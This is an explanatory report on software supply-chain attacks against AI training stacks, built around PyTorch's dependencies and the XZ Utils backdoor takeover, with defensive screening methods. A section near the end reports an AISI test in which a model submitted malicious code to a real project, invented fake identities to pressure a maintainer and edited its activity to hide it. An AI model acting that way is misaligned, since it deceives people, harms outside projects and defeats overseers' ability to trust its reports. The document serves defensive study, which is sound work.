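# Infiltration of Open-Source Dependencies in Machine Learning: XZ Utils, PyTorch Nightly Builds and the Defence of Training Systems

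## What a model-training stack is built from, and how outsiders can enter it

In a software supply chain attack, an intruder tampers at the source with software that the victim already trusts, and the victim then installs it in the ordinary course of work. Companies that train AI models face this risk because they write only a small part of the software they run. The rest consists of dependencies, which are software that other programs need in order to build or run. Most dependencies are open source, meaning that their code is public, and volunteers or other companies maintain them. The best-known attempt at such an attack, on the compression software XZ Utils, lasted from 2021 to 2024. Another, on users of the machine-learning framework PyTorch in December 2022, lasted less than a week.

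### One install command, followed through

PyTorch is an open-source framework for building and training neural networks. When a researcher runs `pip install torch`, pip, Python's standard installer, downloads and installs it automatically.

Pip first contacts a registry, or package index, which is a public store of packages. A package is a bundle of code with a name, a version number and some metadata, and almost anyone can upload one. Python's main registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. PyTorch's page on PyPI carries a warning that PyPI is a store "for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them". The page offers 28 files for version 2.15.0, covering different operating systems, processors and versions of Python. All are wheels, which are archives of ready-to-run code, and the one for an ordinary Linux server is 539 MB.

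The wheel's metadata lists the other packages that torch needs. Pip fetches those, reads their metadata, and repeats this until it has every required package. A dependency of a dependency is called a transitive dependency. Developers can pin a dependency to one exact version, accept a range of versions, or leave the version out. If they leave it out, the installer takes the latest stable release, as *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024) explains.

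Pip then unpacks everything into Python's library folder. Most of the code there runs only when a program imports it. But a package can include a `.pth` file, which can run code every time Python starts, even if no program imports the package, according to Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits*, a tutorial updated in October 2026.

Programmers propose changes to PyTorch's public source code. The PyTorch Foundation counted 3,328 recorded changes from 526 contributors in version 2.13. A maintainer is a person with the right to accept changes to a project and publish its releases, and PyTorch lists seven. Once they accept a change, an automated system called a build pipeline (often "CI/CD") tests the code, compiles it and packages the result.

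Compiling turns readable source into machine code that hardly anyone reads, so users have to trust that a wheel was built from the public source. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of the source and build system that produced a package, would help, but none of the 28 wheels has one.

Many older projects, especially those written in C, publish each version as a release tarball, an archive of its source files. Linux distributions often build their own copies from it. A maintainer may prepare the tarball separately from the public repository, and the two can differ. PyTorch publishes nightly builds, which are automatic daily builds of unreleased code for people who want the newest features. It hosts these on its own package index, which users reach by adding an option to the install command, as in PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*. The nightly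 index also holds many packages from other projects, including numpy, jinja2 and lxml.

A team can run unreleased code without choosing a nightly build. For example, the official container in NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.06* has PyTorch version 2.13.0a0+8145d630e8. The "a0" marks a pre-release, and the string after the plus sign identifies the source snapshot NVIDIA took.

### The layers of a training machine

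Most large training runs start from a container image, a self-contained file system that holds a program and the software it needs. *SBOMproof* (2025) describes how these images are usually built, with further layers added on top of a base image, which is typically a Linux distribution such as Debian.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team trained the 70-billion-parameter version of the Swiss model Apertus on up to 4,096 GPUs, the processors that do the heavy arithmetic. The team derived its containers from NVIDIA's PyTorch image and adapted Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source code for training very large models. The supercomputing centre let users bring their own software stack, and its engineers found that the layers, from Python code down to network drivers, interact in ways that are hard to test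 exhaustively. Checking these interactions for tampering is presumably no easier than testing them for performance.

**Linux distribution and system libraries.** The bottom layer of the stack contains the kernel, which controls the hardware, and libraries for jobs such as compression and encryption. A distribution's packagers take releases from thousands of outside projects, build them and sometimes patch them. Each project may be maintained by a company or by one volunteer in their spare time. A library runs with the privileges of the program that loads it, and system services often run as root, the account with full control of the machine. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend, directly or indirectly, on the XZ libraries. A framework's dependencies can also vary with who packages it. For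 example, the dependencies of Debian's PyTorch package include psutil and requests, which PyPI's version does not require.

**GPU drivers and libraries.** NVIDIA, AMD and Intel maintain the drivers and libraries for their own chips. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel, so malicious code there would control the whole machine. The mathematical libraries above it run with the training job's lower privileges. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes a typical arrangement on a research cluster, where administrators install one NVIDIA driver on each host and a container toolkit connects it to PyTorch images with several versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs.

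**Python and its packages.** Python's core developers maintain the language, but anyone may maintain a package. Packages run with the privileges of the user who started the job, and Python does not isolate packages in the same program from one another. If a training program loads jinja2, a package that fills in text templates, jinja2 can read the same files, memory and passwords in the program's settings as the code that handles the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

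**Training frameworks** include PyTorch and Megatron-LM. Companies pay many of the people who work on them, and changes to them get more scrutiny than changes to a small library. A framework runs on every machine in a training job at once, with access to the weights and the training data.

**Data and experiment tools.** These tools load data, speed up particular calculations and keep track of runs. Their maintainers range from large firms to start-ups and university groups. Databricks, which hosts computing environments for AI work, lists Lightning (for organising training code), polars (for tables of data) and a beta release of flash-attn-4 among the additions to one of its GPU environments. These tools also run with the user's permissions, and they often have access keys for storage and an outside network connection.

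**Developers' own tools.** Editors, editor extensions, command-line programs and AI coding agents run on laptops under the developer's own account. That account can hold login keys for servers, tokens for publishing packages and open sessions with cloud providers. It may be more useful to an intruder than root access to a single training machine, because it can give access to many machines. Coding agents add a new risk because, as Real Python warns, they can install packages whose names the model has made up. It advises requiring approval before they install anything.

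### Counting what arrives

The one command installs torch's dependencies along with torch itself. The registry entry for the October 2026 release, PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* (2026), lists 14 direct dependencies. One of them, cuda-toolkit, is a "meta-package" that contains no software and only installs other packages. PyTorch requests ten of its components, and the list in NVIDIA's *cuda-toolkit 13.2.1* (2026), the version just before the one torch now requires, matches each component to one further package. Sympy and jinja2, two of the other direct dependencies, each require one more package, and both of those packages appear in *torch dependencies*, a log that somebody posted of an older installation.

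| Origin | Direct dependencies | Transitive dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 6: cuda-toolkit, cuda-bindings and the cuDNN, cuSPARSELt, NCCL and NVSHMEM libraries | 10, through cuda-toolkit |
| General Python projects | 7: filelock, typing-extensions, setuptools, sympy, networkx, jinja2, fsspec | 2: mpmath (through sympy), MarkupSafe (through jinja2) |
| Triton, a compiler for GPU code | 1: triton | none counted |
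| Total | 14 | 12 |

That makes 26 dependencies, or 27 packages with torch itself. This is a minimum, since some of the others may have dependencies of their own. A careful team could look into every one of these projects, but a real training environment also includes Megatron-LM, data loaders, experiment trackers and all their dependencies.

The version rules are more troubling than the number of dependencies. PyTorch pins five of its six direct NVIDIA dependencies to an exact version. For the seven general Python projects, it sets either a minimum version or, for filelock and jinja2, no version at all, so a new installation normally takes their latest releases. If an intruder published a malicious version of filelock, new installations of torch would start to pick it up at once, without any change by PyTorch's developers. A team can prevent this with hash pinning, which records the exact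 version and cryptographic fingerprint of each package so that the installer refuses any other file.

Sixteen of the 26 dependencies come from NVIDIA, which has far more money for security than the author of a small library. But PyPI shows 378 projects under a single NVIDIA account, so a stolen credential with publishing rights over the whole account would expose many more projects than one stolen from that author.

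*Meganeura* (2026), a paper on a compact alternative to PyTorch, measured the same kind of dependency tree by size. It followed the package metadata from an earlier version of torch and counted 4.66 GiB of installed files, excluding Python, the operating system's libraries and the GPU driver. Torch and triton made up 1.75 GiB, so more than 60% came from other packages. The experiment also needed a different package source for each chip maker, and each additional index is another place a wrong package can come from. NVIDIA required an extra index, AMD required an extra index with exact version pins, and Intel required a complete replacement of the usual index.

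### What an inventory leaves out

A list like this one, in a standard machine-readable form, is a software bill of materials, or SBOM. NVIDIA publishes SBOMs for its enterprise containers and also signs the containers. On the day a malicious release is discovered, a team without an inventory cannot tell which of its machines have it. But most inventories draw on package managers' records, which omit a good deal of software.

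The vendor's list covers only the vendor's base image. *ML in a Box* (2026), a study of containers in open-source machine-learning projects, found that the base image made up 20.8% of the size of training images. The projects had added the rest. An inventory of the base image therefore covers the smaller part of what runs, although size is a crude measure of risk.

Python developers often copy a compiled library into their package's wheel so that the package works on any Linux machine, a practice called vendoring. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) traces one such copy. The Python package scppin depends on igraph, whose build pipeline installs the XML library libxml2 from a Red Hat package and copies it into the igraph wheel. Installing scppin on a Debian machine therefore also installs Red Hat's libxml2, which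 has a known security flaw and which Debian's updates do not change. Only about 2% of the 100,000 most popular Python packages contain such copies directly, but through dependencies the copies affect 28% of PyPI. Vulnerability scanners either skip the copies or misjudge them, because they cannot identify which distribution's fixes a copy already includes.

Other files belong to no package. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) examined Debian- and Ubuntu-based images among the 5,000 most downloaded on Docker Hub, a public store of container images. It compared the files in each image, excluding the base layer, with what package records could account for. On average, 30% of the files had no owner in the records; the median was 21%, and every image had some. Most such files are harmless. Keeping only those that could affect what a program does when it starts left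 about 1% of files, few enough for a person to check. However, the method treats everything in Python's library folders as accounted for, so it would not have counted a vendored library like igraph's libxml2.

Build tools leave even less trace. Compiling PyTorch from source requires a C++ compiler, and on Linux PyTorch's instructions also call for mkl-static, a version of Intel's math library that the build copies into the finished program. Neither appears among the 14 dependencies. Someone who tampered with the compiler or the build machine could change every wheel without changing the list of dependencies.

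Software can also be added after the inventory is complete. On the Apertus system, the platform inserted the host's GPU driver libraries and network library into each container as it started, so a scan of the stored image would not have found the versions that ran.

A container's inventory doesn't cover laptops or editor extensions, but files that developers keep on their machines can end up inside the container. Reddypalle and colleagues found a GitHub access token in the published image of acme.sh, a popular tool for managing website certificates. A build instruction had copied the project's whole working folder, including hidden files. A later step deleted the file containing the token, but an earlier layer of the image still held it, so anyone who downloaded the image could recover the token. An outsider could have used it to alter the project's source code or releases.

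### Four ways in

That token would have let a stranger act as a trusted member of the project. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) arranges the known attack methods as a tree, with the goal of getting malicious code into software that other people will install and run at the top. Four branches matter most for a training stack.

An outsider can become a maintainer by doing useful work for a project until its owner hands over some authority. Enyedi recounts how the XZ intruder gradually gained trust and then the right to change the code. Without breaking into anything, the intruder ends up with a legitimate role, and every later release goes out under a name that users have learned to trust.

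Hijacking an existing maintainer's account is much quicker, whether by stealing a password or publishing token or by infecting the person's computer. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) ranked account takeover as the second most common method, after typosquatting, in which attackers use package names that resemble popular ones, such as "dajngo" for the web framework Django.

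An intruder who hijacks the build pipeline runs code on the system that builds the software and alters the product there, without targeting the maintainers or changing the public source code. Sometimes a malicious job for one project can tamper with resources that the build system shares among several. In the most famous case, which involved a commercial product, intruders inserted code into updates of SolarWinds' Orion software. According to Enyedi, roughly 18,000 organisations downloaded those updates.

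The last way is to impersonate a package. Typosquatting relies on a user's mistake, but the installer can also fetch the wrong package. In the torchtriton case, somebody registered a package on PyPI under the same name as one on PyTorch's nightly index, and pip preferred the PyPI version (PyTorch, 2022). Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

| Way in | Time before malicious code goes out | Skill it takes | How visible it is |
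|---|---|---|---|
| Become a maintainer | Months to years | Competent programming, patience, a believable identity | Every contribution is public but resembles ordinary work |
| Hijack a maintainer | Hours to weeks | Theft of a credential; sometimes little programming | The real maintainer may notice a release nobody planned |
| Hijack the build pipeline | Days to months | Close knowledge of one project's build system | The public source stays clean; traces lie in build logs and finished files |
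| Impersonate a package name | Minutes to days | Little, once the intruder knows a suitable name | The false package sits in a public registry |

The times are rough estimates based only on cases that were detected. This probably distorts the estimate most for the slow route, in which an intruder becomes a maintainer. A false package in a public registry is fairly easy to find, but an intruding maintainer who has not yet done anything wrong looks the same as an honest one. Knowing of only one case in which an intruder worked for years is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare. Intruders can also combine routes, for example by stealing a publishing token from a hijacked pipeline and using it to pose as the maintainer.

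All four let an intruder enter a dependency long before the systems that use it hold anything valuable. A small library may have a few hundred users when an intruder targets it, and be part of a large AI company's training runs five years later. Early entry is useful only if it leaves a foothold, meaning access that the intruder can use later, whether through running code, a stolen credential or a trusted role. That access may not last or reach training systems. PyTorch typically has three minor releases a year, and each one can remove old code. Stolen tokens can expire, and a malicious package may never get further than a laptop. But organisations also keep old software on purpose. The research cluster in *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* preserves earlier container images so that doctoral students can keep using the environments they started with. A malicious package in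 one of those images would stay available after its maintainers had fixed it everywhere else.

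## Judging who controls a project: the takeover of XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

Becoming a maintainer is the slowest of these routes, and XZ Utils is its one well-documented case. The project's compression library, liblzma, comes with nearly every Linux distribution, so a team that inspected only the 26 packages that come with PyTorch would have missed it. Lasse Collin designed the XZ file format, with help from others, between 2005 and 2008, then maintained the software for years with little help and no pay. In February 2024 a second maintainer, known only as Jia Tan, published a version with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor the next month, before it spread beyond the distributions' test versions.

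### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the campaign's first public trace to 29 October 2021, when Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a patch, or proposed change, that added a small settings file for text editors. A month later Jia Tan sent a fix for an apparent build problem, and on 7 February 2022 Collin accepted some added safety checks in liblzma. Most new contributors start this way, with changes that a maintainer can check in minutes. Anyone who looked up Jia Tan's GitHub account would have taken it for a busy programmer's. It dated from January 2021 and was eventually used to write more than 500 patches across several projects, according to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*.

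In late April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Collin had still not accepted one of Jia Tan's patches. Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of XZ still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow. He added that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role, because Collin's own resources were too limited.

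The messages then got harsher. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote on 7 June, adding that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he was still interested, but that long-term mental health issues, among other things, had limited what he could do. He reminded the list that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". On 14 June Kumar accused him of choking the project. A week later Ens sympathised about his health and suggested that he hand over one of the two versions. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

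Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the worst of the bullying, and the reason he gave was Jia Tan's private help. This suggests that the bullying alone does not explain the promotion. Impatient users are common in open source, and a tired maintainer who gets rude emails from strangers has good reason to promote someone polite who sends useful patches.

The handover itself took more than a year:

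| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 September 2022 | Jia Tan posts the plan for the next major release |
| 30 November 2022 | Collin changes the bug-report address from his own to one that reaches both of them |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merges changes directly into the repository, which shows that the account has commit access |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time, version 5.4.2 |
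| 20 March 2023 | Jia Tan redirects bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software |
| 19 January 2024 | Jia Tan moves the project's website to GitHub Pages and so gains control of it |

Together, these changes meant that users' reports of strange crashes, alerts from failed automated tests and visitors to the website would all reach Jia Tan, sometimes alongside Collin and sometimes alone. None of the changes is odd by itself, since whoever publishes releases needs to hear about bugs, a shared address is better than a personal one, and GitHub hosts websites for free.

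A feature that the backdoor later depended on also passed as routine. In June 2023 a contributor using the name "Hans Jansen" submitted code that chooses the fastest version of a function when a program starts. Collin reworked it and Jia Tan merged it. In July Jia Tan disabled the feature in OSS-Fuzz's test builds, on the grounds that it clashed with one of the testing tools. Cox notes that adding the feature and disabling it could both have been innocent.

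### Pressing the distributions

A malicious release achieves little until distributions adopt it. Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and three days later began emailing Richard W.M. Jones to get it into the next version of Fedora, a distribution that Red Hat sponsors. On 25 March Hans Jansen, absent since the previous summer, asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. By the next day two more accounts had written in support. All three accounts used addresses from free email providers, each made up of a name and a number.

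They had a plausible reason for haste, because a memory-checking tool called Valgrind was reporting errors in 5.6.0 that 5.6.1 fixed. The backdoor had caused those errors. Thorsten Glaser, a Debian contributor, disliked the idea of an outsider bringing in such a large update and asked whether the package's official maintainer was still active. One of the new accounts replied that Debian should fix the bug instead of debating policy, and pointed out that the official maintainer had uploaded nothing for five years. Debian updated the package on 27 March. The next day, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

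On 20 March Collin proposed listing Jia Tan alongside himself as a maintainer of the XZ code in the Linux kernel. Cox finds no sign that Collin meant any harm. If nobody had noticed the backdoor, Jia Tan would have been able to send changes to the kernel too, as a trusted maintainer.

### What the project's records contain

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined the surviving records more systematically. They collected 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the code), 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages. They labelled the messages and code reviews by hand because no standard scheme existed for this kind of attack, and used software to classify 91,263 changed lines as code, tests, documentation or translation.

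In Przymus and Durieux's data, Jia Tan was active for 29 months, from October 2021 to March 2024. Documentation and translations made up more of this activity than code did. The number of languages led them to suspect that Jia Tan was using automatic translation or copying from other projects. Documentation and translation work needs little knowledge of compression and gets little scrutiny, but it still adds to a contributor's history. By 2023 Jia Tan was handling most of the maintenance, including announcements and users' questions.

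Only eight commits were malicious, all of them from 2024. Figures in a separate study of contribution data indicate that Jia Tan wrote about 500 commits in the project's main line of development, so fewer than 2% were malicious. A reviewer who picked ten of them at random after the attack would have had roughly an 85% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Before 2024, a reviewer who read every one would have found no backdoor, although a few had prepared for it.

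During the period of pressure, the project looked healthy from the inside. Eight new people joined a mailing list that had 29 active users, and 65 commits included thanks for somebody's help, compared with a median of 16 in earlier years. Six of the eight newcomers wrote only during that period, which seems suspicious now, though many honest people write to a mailing list about one problem and never come back.

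Public records have gaps and contradictions too. Collin said that much of Jia Tan's help came privately, so the most persuasive part of the campaign may be missing from them. Przymus and Durieux did not have the private messages or the full chat history, and they warn of hindsight bias. They date Jia Tan's first release to December 2022, three months earlier than Cox does. They also say Jia Tan created the project's GitHub organisation and therefore owned it, while Cox says Jia Tan joined an organisation in October 2022. A reviewer should ask a project directly who owns its accounts, because outsiders may not be able to tell.

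Cleaning up took far more work than eight commits would suggest, because Collin had to review almost three years of changes. As an emergency fix, Debian went back to version 5.4.5, but that version also came out after Collin's last release before the attack, when Jia Tan was publishing the releases.

### Who was behind the account

Nobody has publicly identified the person or people who ran Jia Tan's account. The best evidence of a coordinated operation is that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data from security breaches, where long-used addresses often turn up. Cox credits this observation to the journalist Brian Krebs. Securelist adds that Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens made similar spelling and grammar mistakes. The only public clue to Jia Tan's location was an internet address in Singapore belonging to a VPN, a service that hides where a user is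 connecting from.

Commits also store the time zone set on the author's computer. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 commits at UTC+8, the time zone of China and Singapore, and 14 at UTC+2 or UTC+3. The 14 follow daylight saving, with UTC+2 in winter and UTC+3 in summer. Colomar, a Linux developer, thought they might mark visits to an intelligence agency and suspected Israel. The evidence is thin, because much of eastern Europe, from Finland to Greece, keeps the same hours, and anyone can change the time zone on a computer. On one day in June 2023, the account recorded a time at UTC+3 and another at UTC+8 an hour and a half later. Colomar took this to mean that at least two people had access, but one person who faked the time zone and occasionally forgot to do so would have left the same record.

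The malicious commits came at hours when Jia Tan did not usually work. Securelist suggests that someone else was using the account, that the account belonged to a team, or that its owner was in a hurry. There was reason to hurry because the developers of systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, were about to drop the link to liblzma that the attack needed. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson et al., 2025) found that Jia Tan had occasionally submitted harmless code at odd hours as well.

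They also looked for a second author in Jia Tan's writing on GitHub. They measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and tone, and used the k-means algorithm to sort the texts into groups. Two groups gave the clearest separation, with one style common in early 2023 and the other from the middle of that year. But k-means produces as many groups as its user requests, so finding that two work better than three does little to rule out a single author. A single person also writes differently when announcing a release than when arguing with a user.

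Securelist considers three explanations: a small team ran the whole campaign, one person ran all the identities, or Jia Tan was a genuine contributor whom others manipulated in early 2024. In the third case, Kumar and Ens were merely rude. That explanation fits the evidence worst, because the unused addresses would have to be a coincidence and it cannot easily account for Hans Jansen, who supplied a needed part in June 2023 and returned to lobby for the result. Choosing between the first two is mostly guesswork. The third still matters to defenders, because a genuine contributor would have passed any identity check.

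### A procedure for judging a project

A team cannot investigate everyone behind thousands of packages, so it makes sense to begin with small projects whose code runs as root or in every training job, and to ask the same questions about each. Most of the answers were public in the XZ case, and each had an innocent explanation.

| What to find out | What XZ's records showed | Usual innocent explanation |
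|---|---|---|
| How many people actively review changes and publish releases? | One overstretched volunteer in mid-2022 | Most small projects are like this |
| Has control changed hands recently? | New release manager from March 2023 | Retirement, burnout, a new job |
| Who called for the change? | Accounts with no other history, April to June 2022 | Users who are tired of waiting |
| Where do bug and security reports go? | Three changes between November 2022 and January 2024 | A new maintainer needs to see them |
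| Who is urging others to upgrade quickly? | Three little-known accounts, March 2024 | A real bug that affects them |

The number of maintainers can be a misleading measure of a project's safety. On paper, XZ became safer when it went from one maintainer to two, but the second was the intruder. A better measure is the number of recent releases that someone other than their author examined, which can be zero even in a project with five maintainers.

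When control of a project changes hands, the reviewer should note the date and check which installed versions were released afterwards. Setting a fixed end date for extra scrutiny is risky. A team that watched XZ closely for six months after Jia Tan's first release would have stopped in September 2023, five months before the malicious release.

Pressure on a maintainer takes longer to assess because someone has to read old discussions and check what else the people demanding a new maintainer have done, in that project or anywhere else. Changes to contact details are much easier to watch. A team can save a copy of each important project's security policy, bug-report address and testing settings, and have a script report any difference.

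In April 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation warned that XZ was probably not an isolated case. OpenJS, which hosts JavaScript projects, had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders wanted urgent but unspecified vulnerabilities in a popular project fixed, and asked to become its maintainers although they had hardly contributed to it. OpenJS refused. It had also seen a similar pattern in two projects that it did not host. These approaches suggest that other projects should expect such requests, although nobody has shown that they came from the people behind Jia Tan, or even that the senders planned an attack.

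A worrying answer in the table is a reason to look harder at the software. Without accusing anybody, the team can stay on an older pinned version, read the changes since the handover, check the release against its source, or run the package with fewer privileges. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a meeting between researchers and twelve staff from six US government agencies, describes how an intruder can submit a well-known type of coding error and call it a mistake. Focusing on the software avoids this difficulty, because the team wants to keep a flaw off its machines whether or not it was deliberate.

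### What automated screening catches

Some of these questions could be answered automatically. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025), a security engineer at GitLab, tested whether GitHub data alone could pick out Jia Tan. Nealon collected the histories of XZ and 19 other projects that systemd uses directly or indirectly, and stored them in a database that links people to their changes and projects.

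In one search, Nealon looked for people who had approved and merged their own pull requests, the usual way to propose changes on GitHub, without anyone else's review. Forty of 1,996 people had done so. Nealon kept those who first did it within two years of joining a project, and excluded anyone who had joined more than four years before the study and cases where the dates made no sense. This left four people, including Jia Tan, who first did it ten months after joining.

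The other search was for people who had written a large share of a project's commits in a short part of its history. Jia Tan had written 17.4% of XZ's commits while active for 12.5% of its history. Nealon set looser limits, more than 5% of commits and less than 20% of the history, to catch an intruder earlier. After the same four-year exclusion, this search also returned Jia Tan and three others.

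All the others turned out to be legitimate. One of them appeared in both searches, so together the searches produced five false alarms and one real intruder. Six names out of about 2,000 people is a short list, and Nealon considers the result promising. But XZ was in the sample because it was already a known case. At the same rate, searching a stack of 1,000 projects would flag about 250 innocent people to investigate, and quite possibly no intruder. Requiring a name to appear in both searches would have left only Jia Tan and one legitimate contributor to investigate, but one known attack is too few to show how many real intruders this rule would miss.

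Nealon also chose the limits knowing that they had to catch Jia Tan. An intruder who had waited 25 months before merging an unreviewed change would have escaped the first search. Because of the four-year limit, the same search would miss Jia Tan if somebody ran it today, since Jia Tan's first commit was in January 2022. A team would need to run the search continuously and keep the old results. If a team had done that with these limits, the search could have raised an alarm in December 2022, fourteen months before the malicious release.

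Welsh and colleagues propose tracking code, people and their relationships together, and inspecting a component when several measures shift at once. So far they have tried the measures only on XZ. From January 2022 to June 2024, Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines each time a commit touched a file, compared with 47 for Collin. Jia Tan's influence in the network of authors and files also peaked around the time of the malicious changes.

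These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Translations and test files tend to come in large blocks, and Jia Tan added many of both, so the difference in size may mostly reflect a division of labour. An honest contributor taking over from a tired maintainer will also become more influential. Welsh and colleagues compared the intruder mainly with Collin, in a project they already knew had been attacked, and did not measure false alarms. They present the work as a research proposal and leave the thresholds for later.

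### Newcomers, pseudonyms and pay

False alarms can cast suspicion on legitimate maintainers. The person who appeared in both of Nealon's searches had merged 43 of their own changes without review, starting two months after joining. By these measures they looked more suspicious than Jia Tan, but they had met the previous maintainer in person and agreed to take over the project, as open source needs people to do.

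Nealon cleared three of the five because they had email addresses at large technology companies, one because a big open-source project listed them on its website, and one because they had contributed for years under another address. A student, or a volunteer who uses a pseudonym for their own safety, might have none of these. Nealon accepts that people have good reasons for aliases and asks investigators not to presume bad intent. Even so, a check that employees of big companies can pass in five minutes and others cannot pass at all will push small projects towards corporate control. Mistakes can also hurt the victim of an attack. GitHub suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's and restored it several days later.

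The officials whom Hamer and colleagues heard disagreed about whether to check maintainers' identities. Some organisations now do so for every maintainer they rely on, and participants saw this as a protection against sock puppets, false accounts run by one person. Others thought that identity was the wrong test for open source. They argued that a buyer of commercial software knows the company but cannot see how it made the product, whereas open-source work is visible even when its maker is anonymous. One participant objected that this visibility is worth little because hardly anyone is looking. XZ largely supports that objection, since the work was public for more than two years and the person who caught the problem was investigating slow logins.

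Paying maintainers would address the cause more directly. Collin was short of time and energy, and said so in public. With paid help he could have reviewed patches faster, and Kumar would have had no grounds to complain. Officials at the summit also wanted more support for small projects, including those used as transitive dependencies.

Money sent carelessly could have made things worse, though. A sponsor who looked at XZ in 2023 would have seen Jia Tan doing most of the maintenance and might well have paid Jia Tan. Having to provide a name and a bank account would deter some impostors, but an intelligence service can supply both. A sponsor would do better to hire an independent reviewer, acceptable to the existing maintainers, to read each release before it goes out. This would be a small expense for a company that spends heavily on training runs, and it would help volunteers rather than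 put them under suspicion, as screening does. XZ gained a second maintainer after the attack, a long-standing contributor to the project and to Gentoo Linux.

### Whether AI makes patience cheaper

Whoever ran the XZ campaign worked on it intermittently for 29 months. The effort required was a kind of protection, because few attackers would spend so long on one library that might never give them anything. However, much of the work was translating, correcting documentation and answering users, which language models now do quickly and at little cost. Przymus and Durieux expected models to make false credibility easier to build.

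AI doesn't greatly reduce the time needed to earn trust, because trust depends partly on having been around for a long time. But it does let one operator build trust in many projects at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker targets 300 small projects and has a 1% chance of gaining commit access to each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%, so a low success rate per project would no longer be very reassuring.

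A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 gave some evidence of what current models will do. AISI was measuring models' hacking skills by having them retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, looked up the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to press one of them to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

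Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. But AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led it to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The public versions of these models run with safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) nonetheless calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

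One possible excuse is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines how far alignment failures contributed. For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario as a simulation. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated, but for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models had recognised the test.

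The incident is limited evidence about patience, because all of the activity took place within four days. The model did not spend months earning a maintainer's trust. It applied pressure from the start, much as Kumar did, but without useful patches like Jia Tan's, and it failed. Still, a person planning another attack like XZ could supply the patience and use a model to play the supporting personas. AISI thought that several cases had come close to succeeding and that alert people had stopped them, with no technical barrier behind them.

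Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody builds a reputation on them. Honest contributors might comply, but an intruder would not mention the tool. Maintainers will probably have to give less weight to the volume of someone's contributions and more to things that are still hard to fake, such as the in-person meeting that preceded the handover in Nealon's data. This would disadvantage contributors who live far away or need to stay anonymous. A rule that someone other than the author must review every release is fairer to them, and it would also have applied to Jia Tan.

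## Checking that a release matches its source: how the XZ backdoor was hidden and found

XZ's public repository contained the backdoor, disguised as test data, but not the script that built it into liblzma. Jia Tan put that script only in the release tarball, from which Debian, Fedora and many other distributions built their packages. A reviewer who had read every change in the repository would therefore have missed the script.

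### From a test file to remote access

XZ's developers keep a collection of damaged and unusual compressed files to test whether the software handles them properly. According to a note in the repository, written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of these files were made by hand and had no better source than the files themselves. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several more. Two contained the backdoor in scrambled form, and no test in version 5.6.0 used either, as Freund pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024).

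Version 5.6.0 came out the next day. GitHub automatically makes an archive of the repository for every release, but XZ also published its own tarballs, with ready-made configuration files so that users didn't have to install extra tools. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024), the release included four such tarballs, all signed, with an altered copy of a standard build script inside. Jia Tan had also set Git to ignore that script, which kept it out of the repository. Such tarballs normally include many files that the repository lacks, so one more was not suspicious.

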